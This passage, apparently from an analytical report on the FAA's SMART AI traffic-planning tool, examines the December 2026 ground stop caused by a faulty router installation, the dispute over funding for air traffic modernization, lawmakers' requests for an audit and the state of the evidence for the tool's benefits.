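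4. The flood spread through the network and overwhelmed older equipment. At times it affected both the primary and the backup lines at the en-route centres.
5. L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilized. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time.

The companies involved dispute who was responsible. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, and says it has asked the router's manufacturer for new software. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that HPE, which owns the router maker Juniper, says its device did what the installer had configured it to do, and that HPE does not make the router for which L3Harris requested the update. These accounts could all be partly true, since a forced installation, a faulty line and two incompatible devices may each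 have been necessary for the failure. Rose and Martínez (2026) report in *Sean Duffy blames contractor for nationwide ground stop* that Duffy again blamed the contractor at a Senate hearing on 2 December, but conceded that the FAA's oversight had fallen short.

The finding that cleared SMART has held up. Duffy's argument about STARS and ERAM was only partly relevant, because the failure was in the network, not in either system. Better evidence is that the flood came from two identified sites and had no further effect once L3Harris blocked them. The first explanation of the cause was misleading, however. Old equipment was overwhelmed, but the trouble started with a new device that a technician was installing to replace old equipment.

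The ground stop therefore came from a replacement that went wrong, which is a risk of replacing old equipment, the policy that this kind of evidence usually supports. The new line and device were meant to do much the same job as the old ones, but the change still needed an impact analysis and a test with the real equipment connected. It also needed a rule for when to stop. The first attempt had failed 23 days earlier, and a technician who meets unexplained trouble a second time should restore the old arrangement and call an engineer. L3Harris says it has moved thousands of sites and connections to fiber "largely without service interruption." That is a good record, but one bad site was enough to cause the ground stop because nothing kept its signals from reaching the rest of the network.

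The FAA responded better than the Army did with the Patriot because it didn't wait for new software. According to Hanson, the agency switched off the function responsible on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones.

The episode shows how much a learned tool depends on the old equipment beneath it. A perfect plan for the afternoon's traffic is useless if controllers can't rely on their radar and radios. By the FAA's count, airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the agency cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. By comparison, 30 hours of saved flying time is very little. Nationwide ground stops are rare, so this doesn't prove that SMART was a poor use of money, but it is a strong reason to keep the network the top priority.

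The failure also shows why owners should leave time between major changes. Because SMART had gone national three days before, officials had to spend part of the evening explaining whether AI had caused the failure. If SMART had shared equipment with the failing network, engineers would have had to investigate both. The FAA has thousands of sites to upgrade and can't stop all other work for every launch, but it could avoid a national launch in the same week as a second attempt at a failed installation.

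The ground stop provides almost no evidence about whether SMART's advice is good. It is also weak evidence that SMART diverted money from repairs, because the contract averages $73 million a year and Congress had already provided $12.5 billion for modernization.

### Paying for the equipment underneath

Congress approved that $12.5 billion in 2025 for early work on the Brand New Air Traffic Control System, the replacement programme that GAO criticized for lacking a master schedule. The administration asked for another $30 billion days before the ground stop, and the request had risen to $50.1 billion days after it.

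Members of both parties wanted to know what the money was for. NPR reports that when one congressman asked why the figure had risen by $20 billion in five days, Bedford said it was "above my pay grade." Bedford said that about $3.5 billion of the existing money was for later expenses, such as buildings, and that the FAA urgently needed $10 billion for a new software platform and secure digital architecture. Duffy told senators that the FAA had built more in one year than ever before. He also said the agency would spend all of the $12.5 billion within two years, according to *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control* (Rosenberg, 2026).

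Senator Tammy Duckworth made the most useful objection, that a letter of a page and a half was not a plan. Her own cost estimate was $48 billion, close to Duffy's, so the disagreement wasn't mainly about the amount. Without a list of what the $50.1 billion would buy, Congress has no baseline for spotting later additions. A request that grows by two-thirds in five days may reflect a newly discovered weakness, or it may include things that people had wanted for years, and only an itemized account could separate the two.

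*FAA Upgrade Called 'Absolute Failure' During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Representative Troy Nehls, a Republican, said the FAA deployed less than 20 percent of NextGen, the previous programme. Bedford assured Nehls that the new programme would not be a repeat.

The replacement will eventually affect SMART too. Like the town's storm warning, SMART may need retesting or retraining whenever new equipment changes the data it receives. The FAA will get any benefits years earlier by launching SMART while the underlying equipment is still changing, but it will also have more of this work to do. That could be a reasonable choice for a planning tool, provided someone has budgeted for the checks.

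### The objections and the replies

On 13 October, House Democrats asked GAO to audit SMART. They wrote that front-line safety staff "apparently had little to no input" into its development and had received limited training. They also warned that the AI might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information." Ryan's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (2026) reports the request for a pause and lists the lawmakers' concerns as safety testing, controller training and oversight. Six weeks later, after the national launch, House Democrats again asked the FAA for details on testing, training and oversight, according to Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026). The repeated request suggests that they were not satisfied with what they had learned in between.

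The FAA's main reply is that people stay in charge. Transportation officials stress that SMART will not replace human operators, and its advice goes through several people before anyone acts on it. The supplier, the startup Air Space Intelligence, denied that SMART, its other products or its integration with the FAA had caused the ground stop. Duffy argued that the network is breaking and that the FAA has to "go safe, but we have to go fast," though he was speaking about the modernization programme as a whole.

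Human approval addresses the fear of AI controlling aircraft, but not the letter's point about interference. A person with the final say can still be misled, like a physician who abandons a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong suggestion. The worry about hallucination is harder to assess, because the term usually refers to convincing false statements from language models, whereas the public descriptions of SMART focus on traffic and weather forecasts. The more likely problem with those is a wrong forecast presented with as much confidence as a right one.

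The complaint about staff involvement is more serious. London's second dispatch system succeeded partly because its developers worked with the people who would use it, including sceptics. If the FAA did consult few controllers, it may have missed practical problems, such as recommendations that arrive when a controller is too busy to consider them. But the lawmakers used the word "apparently" in their letter, so they were not certain. The controllers' union could provide much better evidence by asking its members how much training they had, how many recommendations they receive and how often they reject them.

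An outside audit would be particularly valuable because the FAA both runs the air traffic system and regulates aviation safety. A private water company that wants to change its dosing, by contrast, has to convince a separate regulator, at least in principle. GAO has no stake in the launch and already knows the FAA's projects well. Its auditors could ask for the records behind the 180 flights and work out what the comparison was.

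The reports of the hearings on 1 and 2 December are mostly about the router, the contractor and the money. Many of the questions about SMART may therefore have to wait for the new Congress, in which Democrats will have the majority. Rick Larsen, who helped lead the request for the audit, is in line to chair the House transportation committee.

### The case, step by step

The table below applies the steps from the town's project to SMART, based on the public record as of early December 2026. "Shown" means independent accounts or events confirm the point, "asserted" means only the FAA or the supplier has claimed it, and "unknown" means it can't be determined from the FAA's announcements and the main press accounts.

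| Step | Shown | Asserted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Weather and congestion delay flights | Present methods close more airspace than storms require | Whether a conventional planning program would do as well |
| Scope | One contract covers SMART and a data system | SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM | Whether either part would be worth having without the other |
| Approval | Lawmakers asked for a pause, and the FAA expanded anyway | None | How the FAA classified the change, and who outside the project reviewed it |
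| Evidence | None | 180 flights saved an average of 10 minutes each | The comparison, the effect on other flights, and the error rate of the forecasts |
| Authority | None | People decide whether to act on each recommendation | How often they refuse, and how long they take |
| Introduction | Washington first, then all 22 centres seven weeks later | The first stage went well | What result would have stopped the expansion |
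| Later growth | Coverage has already grown once | AI is not in charge of flight control | Which uses the FAA has ruled out, and who must approve a new version |

The FAA sensibly limited the harm a bad model could do. It started SMART in one region and in an advisory role and, if Duffy's description is right, kept it apart from the systems that separate aircraft. This makes the gaps in the evidence much less alarming than they would be for a tool that issued instructions to pilots. SMART is also easy to withdraw at present, because staff planned traffic for most of the country without it until 10 November and still know how. They will be less able to do so in five years, particularly if the FAA trains new traffic managers mainly on SMART.

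The weakest step is the move from one region to the whole country. The FAA may well have set conditions for it and met them, but outsiders can't easily tell. If the agency had published its conditions in September, lawmakers could have compared them with the results in November. Without them, a saving of 10 minutes on 180 flights looks like a success mainly because nobody had publicly defined failure.

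From now on, expanding what SMART does will probably matter more than expanding where it is used. The fact sheet already lists routing around congestion, finding gaps in storms, reopening restricted airspace faster and better managing arrivals at airports. FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control* adds recommendations on how flights are scheduled. Each use has its own hazards, so a safety case for one would provide little evidence about another. A poor schedule costs money months later, while a poor arrival plan can crowd the airspace around an airport within the hour.

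The FAA will face strong pressure to send SMART's recommendations straight to controllers' screens, because passing each one through a specialist, the command centre and a controller takes time, and some gaps in storms will close before the advice arrives. Sending them directly would mean connecting SMART to ERAM. Even if the data and the model stayed the same, the FAA would lose the separation between the two systems that Duffy relied on when asked about the ground stop. The FAA should treat that connection as a significant change, with a new safety case and an outside review before the first centre uses it.
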